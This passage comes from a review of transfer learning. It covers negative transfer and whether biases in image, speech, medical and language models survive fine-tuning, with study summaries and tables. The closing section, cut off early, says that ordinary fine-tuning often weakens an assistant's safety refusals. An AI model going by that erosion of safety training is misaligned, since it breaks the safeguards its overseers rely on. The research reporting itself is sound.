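In other cases, the source task taught the network the wrong things. Harsy and colleagues trained their models to reconstruct hidden parts of scans. This improved their transformer's classification of whole scans by 8.3 points of AUC, but their convolutional network classified them less well than the same network trained from scratch. They suspect that reconstruction taught the convolutional network local detail, whereas classification requires a judgement about the entire scan. The pre-trained convolutional network was their best model at outlining organs and tumours, which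 depends on local detail.

*Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) gives a mathematical explanation for some failures of this kind. If two tasks share only a weak signal, a base model can harm performance on the target task even if it trained on plenty of clean data. Long training leaves the model with large weights, which amplify noise in the target data without strengthening the shared signal. In 1992, Pratt had already traced negative transfer to large leftover weights.

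Bad source data can have the same effect. *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (2025) describes an image test in which 80% of the source labels were wrong. Most transfer methods then scored close to random guessing on the target task, lower than a network trained without transfer.

### When the benefit is real

Reuse is most likely to help when target data is scarce and the base model was trained on similar inputs. But the measured gain means little unless the comparison network was properly trained from scratch.

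For brain scans, pre-training helped more when labelled data was scarcer. *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining* (2026) reports that pre-training raised the Dice score by 8.9% in relative terms when half the labelled scans were available, and by 19.3% when only a quarter were. The quality of the fine-tuning data also matters. In tests on prostate scans, *Impact of Clinical Image Quality on Efficient Foundation Model Finetuning* (2025) found that fine-tuned models could fail to beat models without pre-training if the fine-tuning data contained too few high-quality images.

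Similar inputs help, but the source task also has to teach the distinctions that the target task needs. ImageNet has many images of cars but doesn't distinguish between car models. BRANT was pre-trained on electrical recordings from inside the brain, which seem closer to muscle signals than Chronos-2's general forecasting data, yet BRANT gained far less.

Pre-training can also matter more when a model meets inputs unlike its target training data. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares DINOv2, a general image model that had never trained on medical images, with carefully tuned networks trained from scratch. With the full training set, both approaches performed equally well on familiar kinds of images, but the adapted DINOv2 was better on all eight test sets from other sources. In the TRI team's simulations, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions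 and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions. This fits the two-weight example, where the starting weights determine the model's behavior in directions the target data doesn't cover. A developer who tests only on familiar inputs can therefore underestimate what reuse contributes.

A poorly trained baseline makes reuse look more helpful than it is. Isztl and colleagues trained every network for 100 passes through the data, 256 images at a time. For their smallest dataset, that is fewer than 900 training steps, whereas Kornblith and colleagues' networks needed an average of about 19,500 to approach their best results from scratch. *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making* reports an even larger gap between reuse and training from scratch, on about 2,000 plant photographs. One transformer trained from scratch was at chance level on all three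 diseases, but it was at least 96% accurate when it started from ImageNet weights. Older designs gained at most 6 points from reuse. The study used the same training schedule with and without pre-trained weights, so we can't tell whether the transformer would have learned from scratch with more time.

The baseline's design also matters. On a pancreas dataset, Harsy and colleagues' fixed-design network scored 56.5 when trained from scratch and 61.8 after pre-training. A network whose design suited the dataset scored 63.7 from scratch, so the better design raised the score more than pre-training did. Combining that design with pre-training gave 67.0.

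Studies disagree on whether longer training lets time-series forecasting models that start from random weights catch up with those that start from a language model's weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that the language model's weights gave a large early advantage, but that both kinds of model had similar errors after 4,096 steps. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025), the models with random weights stopped improving early, at a higher loss, while the pre-trained models were still improving when the experiment ended.

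## Do biases survive fine-tuning in image and speech models?

Biases can survive fine-tuning, especially when removing them would not improve the model's fit to the target data. Results from real image networks are mostly consistent with the two-weight example on this, but they differ on how easily a developer can remove an inherited bias. For speech and medical models, it is often unclear whether reusing pre-trained weights caused the bias.

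### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman and colleagues planted a bias themselves, so they knew its source. They added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, left the labels unchanged, and trained a ResNet-18 network on the altered dataset. They trained another copy of the network on the original photographs. Then they adapted both to a range of other image tasks, using target images without squares. Finally, they pasted the square onto test images that each network had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong.

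When only the last layer was retrained, the networks with squares in their pre-training data consistently made more of these errors. Full fine-tuning reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. That result depends partly on the network design. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the square affected every other design tested less than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning.

Adding the square to more dog photographs made the base model more sensitive to it, but the derived models showed no clear trend. The sensitivity carried over even when only a small share of the photographs had the square. So a base model's sensitivity to an irrelevant feature may not predict how sensitive a derived model will be.

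Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding the square to target images at random, so that it no longer predicted any category. This worked with full fine-tuning but only partly with frozen features. The frozen features that respond to the square are probably also useful for the target task, so the last layer can't just discard them.

### Dogs with people, and age judged by gender

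In a more natural example than the yellow square, Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but not with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 dogs and 485 cats with no people in any picture. A person in the picture still strongly affected the network's predictions, both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning. This fits the two-weight example, since the target data contained no people.

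Salman and colleagues trained a network to classify faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as young or old. The source data had 4,000 young women and 4,000 old men, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. They then fine-tuned the network on 10,000 other faces, with equal numbers of young and old people within each gender, so gender no longer predicted age. One version of this target set contained only women, one was 80% women, and one had equal numbers of women and men.

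The association between gender and age survived in all three versions, even when every layer could change. Each time, the network was more sensitive to gender than one trained on balanced source data. (The main text labels one graph as showing equal numbers of men and women, but according to the appendix, which also has the equal-split results, it shows the set with 80% women.) Balanced target data and full fine-tuning had together removed the yellow square, but they were not enough here. One possible reason is that the source and target tasks were the same, so the network already classified many faces correctly and there was less error to drive further changes.

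### Tennis balls and chain-link fences

Salman and colleagues also looked for biases that ordinary ImageNet networks already have. Pasting a yellow circle onto any photograph pushed the network towards the answer "tennis ball", and a pattern of crossed wires pushed it towards "chainlink fence". CIFAR-10 has neither category, but pasting the same shapes onto its images still shifted the answers of networks fine-tuned from ImageNet heavily towards particular categories, while the answers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch stayed spread almost evenly. The fence pattern had similar effects on networks adapted to birds, flowers, food and scenes.

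This design compares three models: the base model, the derived model, and a model trained from scratch on the same target data. The model trained from scratch is needed to check whether the sensitivity comes from the target data or the pasted shape would confuse any classifier, and the base model to check whether fine-tuning created the problem. If the base and derived models are sensitive and the model trained from scratch isn't, reuse is the likely cause.

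Even this comparison can't show which part of pre-training was responsible, because one network was pre-trained on all of ImageNet and the other on none of it. The yellow-square experiment gives better evidence of the cause because its two base models differed only in the squares.

### Overwriting a bias with target data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) were more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained one base model to recognise gender in CelebA photographs and three control models to recognise hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each model on 1,024 images to detect one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without the attribute whom the model labels as having it.

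For seven attributes, the gender-trained model was no more biased than the most biased control. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it was more biased. The model was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data and when the attribute was harder to learn than gender. More data generally reduced the inherited bias, and the gender-trained and control models became equally biased after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

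Wang and Russakovsky then tried to reduce bias by changing the target data. They used published base models and a test set in which women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. When the fine-tuning data had the same 20%, the most accurate model had a gap of 46 percentage points in false positive rates. Raising the share of women to 30% cut the gap to 27 points and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points, and the AUC fell slightly to 0.85. Developers who can't collect new images can give more weight to some existing ones, but this helped less, leaving a gap of 17 points at a weighted share of 40%.

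They also studied groups that are rare in the source data. On photographs of everyday objects from a wide range of regions, a model pre-trained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, and one pre-trained on a more geographically diverse collection scored 13.1%. Only 10% of the 128 fine-tuning images came from the diverse target collection. Doubling that share raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%, so about 13 well-chosen images can matter more than the choice of base model. The other model wasn't fine-tuned on the extra images, so the ImageNet model may still be at a disadvantage when both get them.

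### Why the two results differ

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That explains part of the difference, since balanced data removed the yellow-square bias once the layers were unfrozen. But it can't explain the result on CelebA faces, where the bias also survived full fine-tuning. A shortage of data can't explain that result either, because Salman and colleagues used 10,000 faces, more than twice as many as it took for the models to become equally biased in the test of bags under the eyes.

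These results are compatible because the target data differed. Wang and Russakovsky's target data always included both women and men, so training could correct a false association, but in many of Salman and colleagues' experiments the target data never included the misleading feature. Adding the missing examples only works for biases a developer knows about, and a developer fine-tuning a classifier of small animal and vehicle pictures would not think to add yellow circles.

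The two studies also measured different things. Salman and colleagues compared models derived from biased and unbiased bases, which isolates the inherited bias. When Wang and Russakovsky changed the target data, they measured the final model's total bias, and some of the original 46-point gap must have come from the skewed target data. Developers mainly care about total bias, and these results are good evidence that changing the target data can reduce it with little effort. The results are weaker evidence that fine-tuning erases the bias inherited from the base model.

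### CLIP and the problem of measuring transfer

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, looked for bias transfer in CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Developers often connect CLIP to a language model to answer questions about pictures. The researchers did this with ten CLIP models that were similarly accurate but differed in bias. They froze CLIP and the language model and trained only a small network connecting the two.

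In 28 tests using several measures of bias by gender, skin tone and other traits, there was no statistically significant correlation between how biased a CLIP model was and how biased the finished system was. The finished system also didn't reliably work better for the same group as CLIP had before adaptation. For example, a CLIP model that did better on images of lighter-skinned people could become part of a system that answered questions more accurately about darker-skinned people.

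Ramos and colleagues suggest that the systems become alike because the connecting network has to convert every CLIP model's output into a form the same language model can use. The average similarity between the models' image representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training.

However, ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The strongest correlation, 0.61, narrowly missed significance. The tests also can't detect a bias that all ten models share and pass on equally. The effect of Salman and colleagues' yellow square transferred even though its strength in the base model didn't predict its strength in the derived one, so biases can transfer without such a correlation.

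Bias in the base model is also hard to summarise in one number. One CLIP model had the fourth-lowest gender bias across a whole image collection but the highest on pictures of guitars.

### Speech recognition

In speech models, fine-tuning can make recognition more accurate without making it more equal across groups of speakers. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) studied models pre-trained on recordings without transcripts. They trained a one-layer speech recogniser on the output of each layer and compared its errors across groups. Errors were more common for children and non-native speakers from the first layer onwards. The gaps were generally largest in the layers that gave the best overall recognition.

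Herron and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on transcribed English speech and repeated the test. Overall errors fell, especially in the later layers, but the gaps between groups barely changed. A fairness method, which trains middle layers to identify speakers and later layers to ignore who is speaking, made little difference.

They conclude that pre-training establishes the bias and that fine-tuning does not easily remove it. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the fine-tuned models with one trained from scratch on the same speech. Models pre-trained on many languages, or only on French, showed similar gaps for non-native English speakers, so some speech may be harder for all of these models regardless of their pre-training data. The recognisers also had only one layer, and a more powerful one might correct some of the gap.

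### Medical images

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) describes a real case much like the hospital label in the two-weight example. In an ImageNet network that had never trained on X-rays, one component focused on the corner of the image, where hospitals often print text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After full fine-tuning on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of those 123. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the text is correlated with disease in the training data, so the loss never penalises the network for reading it.

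It is less clear that the text affects diagnoses. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the same component in a separately fine-tuned classifier, 5% of its predictions changed, but predictions for the affected images changed no more often than the others. They suggest that other components carry the same information. The text may also have little influence on the diagnosis.

In *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, Salmani and Lewis compared a network pre-trained on ImageNet with the same design trained from scratch, using brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The pre-trained network was 92.3% accurate and the other 91.7%, but the difference between the best and worst age groups was 5.25 percentage points with pre-training and only 0.99 without. Salmani and Lewis trained only the last layers of the pre-trained network and every layer of the other, so freezing the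 earlier layers may have caused the larger gap. The scans also came from only 200 people.

Reusing pre-trained weights can also help disadvantaged groups. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* reports that pre-training generally improved heart-attack prediction more for women than for men. The best network did somewhat worse on women than on men when trained from scratch, but better on women after pre-training. Women may have benefited more because the source data contained many normal heart recordings, which would help most in groups where heart attacks are rarer.

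The choice of base model doesn't always matter much for fairness. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* found similar, modest gaps by sex and age across all its base models, so the gaps may come from the target data. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compared models pre-trained on 904,170 eye photographs from either Britain or China. It found fairness gaps between age groups, but sex and ethnicity had little effect.

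### Repairing a biased model

Fine-tuning on balanced data doesn't reliably repair a biased medical model. In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a skin cancer detection network on about 3,600 images balanced by skin tone, then tested it on two other collections, Fitzpatrick-17k and DDI. The gaps below combine the differences between lighter and darker skin in true-positive and false-positive rates, so smaller is better. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

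| Method | Fitzpatrick AUC | Fitzpatrick gap | DDI AUC | DDI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.586 | 0.159 | 0.601 | 0.113 |
| Balanced full fine-tuning | 0.586 | 0.160 | 0.592 | 0.141 |
| The same, with a penalty for gaps | 0.587 | 0.123 | 0.580 | 0.128 |
| SWiFT | 0.668 | 0.096 | 0.625 | 0.064 |

For each weight, SWiFT estimates how much the weight affects the gap between groups and how much it affects correct diagnosis. It uses the ratio of the two to calculate a number M between 0 and 1, which is higher for weights that affect the gap more relative to diagnosis. During training, it multiplies each weight's updates by its M, so weights that matter mainly for diagnosis barely change. After adjusting the earlier layers, SWiFT resets the last-layer weights most associated with bias to zero and retrains that layer.

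The third row of the table is the most useful comparison, because that method also used balanced data and a penalty for gaps but updated all weights freely. SWiFT did better on both collections. Its advantage was smaller for gender, where balanced full fine-tuning reduced the gap from 0.031 to 0.022 on one collection and hardly changed it on another. All the skin-tone results are poor for a diagnostic tool, even after repair. These experiments repaired a model for the task it already performed, so they don't show how well selective updates work when the task changes.

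Another option is to balance the pre-training data. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) describes classifiers pre-trained on computer-generated scans and fine-tuned on real ones. Balancing the generated scans across demographic groups improved fairness much more than rebalancing the real ones. Pre-training on generated scans with the same skew as the real data did worse than using no generated scans. Wang and Russakovsky recommend changing the fine-tuning data because it is much smaller and cheaper to change, but generated images may make balanced pre-training affordable too.

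*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) proposes freezing all but the last layer of a balanced base model, since full fine-tuning on skewed target data could bring the bias back. Freezing can therefore preserve a good starting point, just as it preserved the yellow square.

No single demographic mix of fine-tuning data is always best. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a chest X-ray model to detect enlarged hearts. With 100 positive examples, training only on people under 60, or only on people aged 60 and over, gave better overall results than training on a mix of ages. With 500, neither had a significant advantage over the mix. The pattern was different on eye photographs. The researchers didn't measure variation between training runs, so chance may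 explain some of these differences.

Developers also can't judge fairness from accuracy or from how much a model's features reveal about a patient. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, tested several ways of adapting a frozen X-ray model. The most accurate method didn't consistently reduce performance gaps between patient groups. When the researchers varied which layers the method used, the early layers revealed the least about patients' race but produced the largest gaps.

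The best layers to freeze or update also vary. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer holds a misleading association. Earlier layers tended to pick up the misleading feature and later ones to lose the useful features. The balance depended on the dataset and the network's design, so a repair that works for one model may need different settings for another.

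## Do social biases survive adaptation in language models?

Social biases often survive adaptation in language models, but it is hard to tell how much of a finished system's bias came from the pre-trained weights. Text written by people tends to contain the same stereotypes whatever its source, so a model can learn them from fine-tuning data as well as from pre-training. Studies that seem to contradict each other mostly differ in how they measured bias and adapted the model.

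### The bias transfer hypothesis

According to the bias transfer hypothesis, stereotypes that a language model learns in pre-training cause harm in the tasks developers later adapt it to. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* and tested it by fine-tuning RoBERTa for two tasks. The first was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. They compared how often the classifier recognised, for example, surgeons whose biographies had originally used "she" and those whose biographies had used "he". The second was to flag toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and they examined the classifier's errors on comments that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people.

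Before fine-tuning a language model, researchers added random noise to its word embeddings, removed the part of the embeddings that encodes gender, or replaced all the pre-trained weights with random ones. None of these changes did much to reduce bias in the occupation classifier. However strongly the embeddings were debiased, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Disparities across occupations were almost the same with and without pre-training, with a correlation of 0.93. For toxic comment classification, the correlation was 0.64. The typical bias fell slightly without pre-training, but the largest biases did not.

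The fine-tuning data explained much more of the disparity than the base model's pronoun preference did. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the recognition rate for "she" biographies relative to "he" biographies. A drop in the base model's pronoun preference as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that relative rate.

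But when Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the disparities hardly changed. They point out that pronoun counts are only a rough sign of bias in the data, since balancing them doesn't change how people write about men and women. Wang and Russakovsky had much more success balancing images.

Another of their experiments does show bias transfer. They removed every mention of the group terms from the toxic-comment data before fine-tuning. The pattern of bias across groups then no longer resembled the original in models without pre-training (a correlation of 0.09), but was almost unchanged in pre-trained models (0.93). The comparison isn't perfect, because even with the terms left in, the toxicity classifier without pre-training was only 67% accurate, compared with 94% for the pre-trained one. Steed and colleagues suggest that if people on the web often use "gay"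 as an insult, RoBERTa can treat the word as toxic even if it never appears in the fine-tuning data. Salman and colleagues found the same in images, where biases survived when the target data never included the misleading feature.

Either the pre-trained weights or the fine-tuning data can be enough to produce a social bias in the fine-tuned model. When both contain the same stereotype, removing it from one still leaves it in the other. An experiment that changes only the base model will then show little effect, even if the base model's bias is harmful.

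### Debiasing on one task to help with another

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion about changing the base model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task with a bias-reduction method, replaced the last layer, and fine-tuned the model again on a second task without any such method.

For hate speech, the method penalised the model for relying on group words like "Muslim", measured by how much the prediction changed when the word was left out. The table shows how much the final classifiers' false alarms varied across group terms in test sentences built from templates, so lower is better. Gab is a social network and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum. In the first results column, each round of training used one half of the Gab data.

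| Training | Gab, then Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both, no debiasing | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both, debiasing in the first round | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Second dataset only, with debiasing | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Debiasing carried over well when both rounds of training used the same kind of data. When the dataset changed, most of the improvement came from the extra round of training rather than from debiasing. From Stormfront to Gab, the score fell by 7.8 points with debiasing and by 6.0 points without it. The 1.8-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Debiasing directly on the final task worked far better in all three cases.

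The effect of debiasing a model before its final fine-tuning varied by task. Toxicity classifiers often wrongly flag tweets in African American English. Debiasing on an earlier dataset raised the share of these tweets that the classifier accepted from 78.8% to 81.2%, while debiasing on the final dataset lowered it slightly. Another test required the model to identify the person a pronoun referred to. Training it on occupations first made it more biased than ordinary fine-tuning did, and debiasing that first round removed only part of the added bias.

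Jin and colleagues also tried freezing the debiased weights, which reduced bias in one of three cases and increased it in the other two. They suggest that a frozen model is less flexible and so relies on simple, misleading cues.

Steed and colleagues see their results as broadly compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, who retrained the whole model on a task similar to the final one. Steed and colleagues' debiasing method edited only the embeddings. A model that has learned to classify text without relying on group words carries more debiasing into the final task than a model in which only the embeddings have changed.

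### Wrong nationalities in summaries

A model that writes text has more ways to express what it learned in pre-training than a classifier, which chooses from a short list of labels. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, studied summaries of Wikipedia biographies. They replaced each person's name with one from another country and left the rest of the text unchanged. When they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to Naoki Tsukahara, a fine-tuned BART model wrote that he was born in Tokyo, although the text still described him as a former athlete from France.

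BART made this kind of mistake in 27% of summaries with an Asian name, 13% with a European name, and under 4% with a name from Africa or the Americas. To see whether the errors came from pre-training, Ladhak and colleagues asked the base model to fill in the country in sentences such as "[Name] is a citizen of [country]". It was right for 71% of the Asian names but only 14% of those from the Americas. Across countries, the base model's accuracy had a correlation of about 0.8 with the error rate in summaries. The correlation was above 0.9 when they fine-tuned BART on either of two cleaner news collections, even though the errors became much rarer.

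The adaptation method also affected the error rate. The overall rate was 12.9% with full fine-tuning, 6.7% with adapters, and 4.6% with training only the last layer. Adapters reduced summary quality only a little, but training only the last layer reduced it more and made the model copy longer passages from the text. Asian names still caused the most errors with every method.

This is good evidence that the base model's associations influence the summaries, but it doesn't prove that they cause all the errors. News articles also link Vietnamese names with Vietnam, so the fine-tuning data may have reinforced the association. Ladhak and colleagues had no model trained from scratch for comparison. They also note that some names are easier to link to one country than others. Japanese is strongly tied to Japan, while Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania.

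Political leanings may spread in a similar way. Feng, Park and Tsvetkov (2023) traced political opinions from training text to language models, and then to biased detectors of hate speech and misinformation.

### Bias after prompting

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that earlier work could mislead developers into assuming that a base model's biases don't matter. The Apple team tested four models with 7 to 70 billion weights: Mistral, Falcon and two sizes of Llama. Each test sentence mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to decide which person the pronoun meant. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the model chose that occupation for female pronouns from the rate for male pronouns. They did this first by letting the model continue the text, and then by asking a multiple-choice question, with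 or without worked examples.

The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models. On a separate question-answering test, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for social class. They were weaker for some other traits, as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

It is less surprising for bias to persist after prompting than after fine-tuning, because a prompt doesn't change any weights. The researchers measured the same network twice, on the same sentences. The models' gender biases also resembled the real distribution of men and women across American occupations, so even two unrelated models might have similar scores. Sivakumar and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish a cause.

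A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a bias. In the largest Llama model, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points when the researchers asked a plain multiple-choice question, although the model still favoured men and women for much the same occupations.

Their comparison of base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions is more relevant to weight reuse, because fine-tuning changed the weights. It covered only two pairs of models. The correlation was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon, so most of it remained.

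No prompting remedy worked consistently. Asking the smaller Llama model to avoid bias made little difference, and asking it to review its own answers made the bias slightly worse. One method first replaced gendered words with neutral placeholders, then asked the question again with the original words. It cut the same model's average bias from about 28 points to 6, but in the other three models the correlation with the original bias stayed at 0.88 or higher.

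The researchers also put a reversed stereotype in the prompt, such as a statement that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. In the largest Llama model, the correlation became −0.80, so the prompt largely reversed the pattern of bias. In Falcon, it stayed at 0.87.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that researchers often measure bias differently in the base model and the derived model. Sivakumar and colleagues give the example of a 2022 study by Cao and colleagues, which scored base models on the probability they assigned to stereotyped sentences, but scored adapted models by running a separate stereotype detector on text they generated. A low correlation between two such scores could mean that the bias didn't transfer, or only that the scores measure different things.

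A made-up example shows how this can hide a real link. Suppose four base models associate medical jobs and building trades with men to different degrees, and both biases carry over in full, so the numbers are the same before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Bias on medical jobs | Bias on building trades |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 10 |
| D | 40 | 30 |

If a researcher tests the base models on medical jobs and the derived models on building trades, the correlation between their bias scores will be zero even if every bias has transferred. Testing both on the same jobs gives a correlation of 1, but it would still be 1 if fine-tuning had halved every score. A researcher who uses a single measure can therefore detect that the biases transferred but may miss that they shrank.

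Real tests can disagree in a similar way. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models pre-trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit posts raised racial bias on one common benchmark and lowered it on another. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) notes that tests of intrinsic bias aren't enough to show how bias will appear in a model's outputs.

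The type of model may also matter. RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words, and a developer who turns it into a classifier gives it a new last layer. Llama and BART keep their output layer from pre-training and use it to write text, and the target data rarely determines every word they might write. But Cao and colleagues found little transfer after fine-tuning in either RoBERTa-like models or models that predict the next word, so model type can't be the whole explanation.

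The method and content of adaptation probably explain more. Prompting doesn't change the weights, and instruction tuning covers a wide range of subjects, few of which concern gender and jobs. But Steed and colleagues' occupation classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of biographies that directly linked the two. Fine-tuning is most likely to replace an inherited bias with a better or worse one when the target data contains a lot of information on the same subject.

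### Unlearning stereotypes before fine-tuning

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested the hypothesis by removing a bias from the base model and checking whether later decisions became fairer. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi with 2 to 8 billion weights. The training questions asked, for example, who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The loss was

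−λ₁L_unlearn + λ₂L_learn + λ₃L_gap + λ₄L_norm.

L_unlearn is the usual loss for predicting the stereotyped answer, and the minus sign makes training lower that answer's probability. L_learn raises the probability of the other answer. L_gap is the squared difference between the two probabilities, and L_norm penalises changes in how the model responds to neutral prompts. The λs weight each term.

The third term matters because the aim is balance. When Arzaghi and colleagues used a standard unlearning method without this term, Gemma's probability of choosing the stereotyped answer fell from 0.81 to zero, which reversed the bias. With the full loss, the probability fell to 0.45.

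They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on three collections of personal records. One task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured fairness between men and women in three ways for each model and dataset, and 23 of the 27 comparisons improved when the model had unlearned the stereotypes first. Accuracy didn't change significantly. The table compares the change in the base model with the change in one of those measures, the difference in error rates between men and women on the income task.

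| Model | Stereotype gap in base model | Error-rate gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| Gemma | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| Phi | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.399 → 0.362 |

Unlearning removed 85% to 93% of the stereotype gap but only 7% to 11% of the gap in the final decisions. This fits Steed and colleagues' finding that most of the disparity comes from the fine-tuning data, though it suggests that the base model contributes a little. The income data contains large differences between men and women, which unlearning stereotypes can't change.

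Not all the results were favourable. On a small dataset of German credit applications, Llama's error-rate gap rose from 0.130 to 0.240. The statistical tests counted only whether each measure improved, not by how much. The study also had no control model that received a similar amount of neutral training. Such a control matters because an extra round of training reduced bias in Jin and colleagues' classifiers even without debiasing.

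Arzaghi and colleagues got the most consistent results by combining unlearning with a change to the target data. They added a copy of each record with the person's gender switched, so that gender alone was less predictive. The combination significantly improved all three fairness measures, while changing the data alone significantly improved only one.

### When bias appears in pre-training

Yahia and colleagues measured bias in more than 780 saved versions of language models from different points in training. Their main tests compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences that differed in a stereotyped word, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an open model, developed most of its preference for stereotypes in the first 6.8% of pre-training. Its overall bias then changed little, even when the developers turned it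 into an assistant.

The researchers think models learn stereotypes the same way they learn the rest of language, from words that often occur together. As evidence, they found that a model's preference for a stereotype tended to be stronger when the words involved appeared together more often in its training text. This relationship emerged within the first few thousand training steps, while the model was rapidly getting better at predicting words.

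On another measure, the change came much later. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, asked Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, whether a person in a sentence was male, female or of unspecified gender. It became clearly better and more confident at answering "male" than "female" only after about 80,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Stopping there would have lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7% and cut the gap between the two answers from 0.73 to 0.05 on the researchers' scale.

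The two findings are compatible because a model can prefer stereotyped sentences long before it can answer questions about them. Yahia and colleagues found that early versions of their models often couldn't give a valid answer to a question. An older stereotype score for Patel and colleagues' model barely changed over the period when they saw the gap open. Only whoever does the pre-training can stop it early, and Patel and colleagues warn that doing so could make other biases worse.

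Yahia and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of three small models to find out whether assistants inherit the base model's internal representation of a bias. They added noise to the word that named a group, which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotype. Then they restored the original signal at a single point in the network and measured how much of the preference returned. Signals from the base model worked about as well in the post-trained model as its own did, and vice versa. Post-training did change the strength of some biases. Stereotyping by profession rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

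Swapping the fine-tuning data between two base models is a more direct way to find the source of a bias. A bias that stays with the base model came from pre-training, and one that follows the data came from fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes this test for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from logical choices. According to Yahia and colleagues, pre-training was the main source. The same test could separate the two sources of social bias, which correlations between a model and its derivative can't do.

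Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. Their results show that ordinary post-training leaves most of the bias in place, but they didn't test post-training designed to remove it. Arzaghi and colleagues used unlearning to remove bias from models that had already been through pre-training and post-training, and greatly reduced one gender bias. The unlearning also reduced gender bias on two broader benchmarks that weren't part of its training data, though they didn't test other kinds of bias, such as racial or religious bias.

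## Does safety training survive later fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning an assistant for another purpose often weakens its safety training, even if the new data contains nothing harmful. Some models keep nearly all their refusals and others lose most of them, depending on the data and the training settings. The weakened models usually still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, and a little extra training can often restore the refusals. Refusals seem less durable than many of the social biases that language models learn in pre-training.

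### How developers train and test refusals

Assistants usually learn to refuse during post-training, partly from examples that pair harmful requests with refusals.

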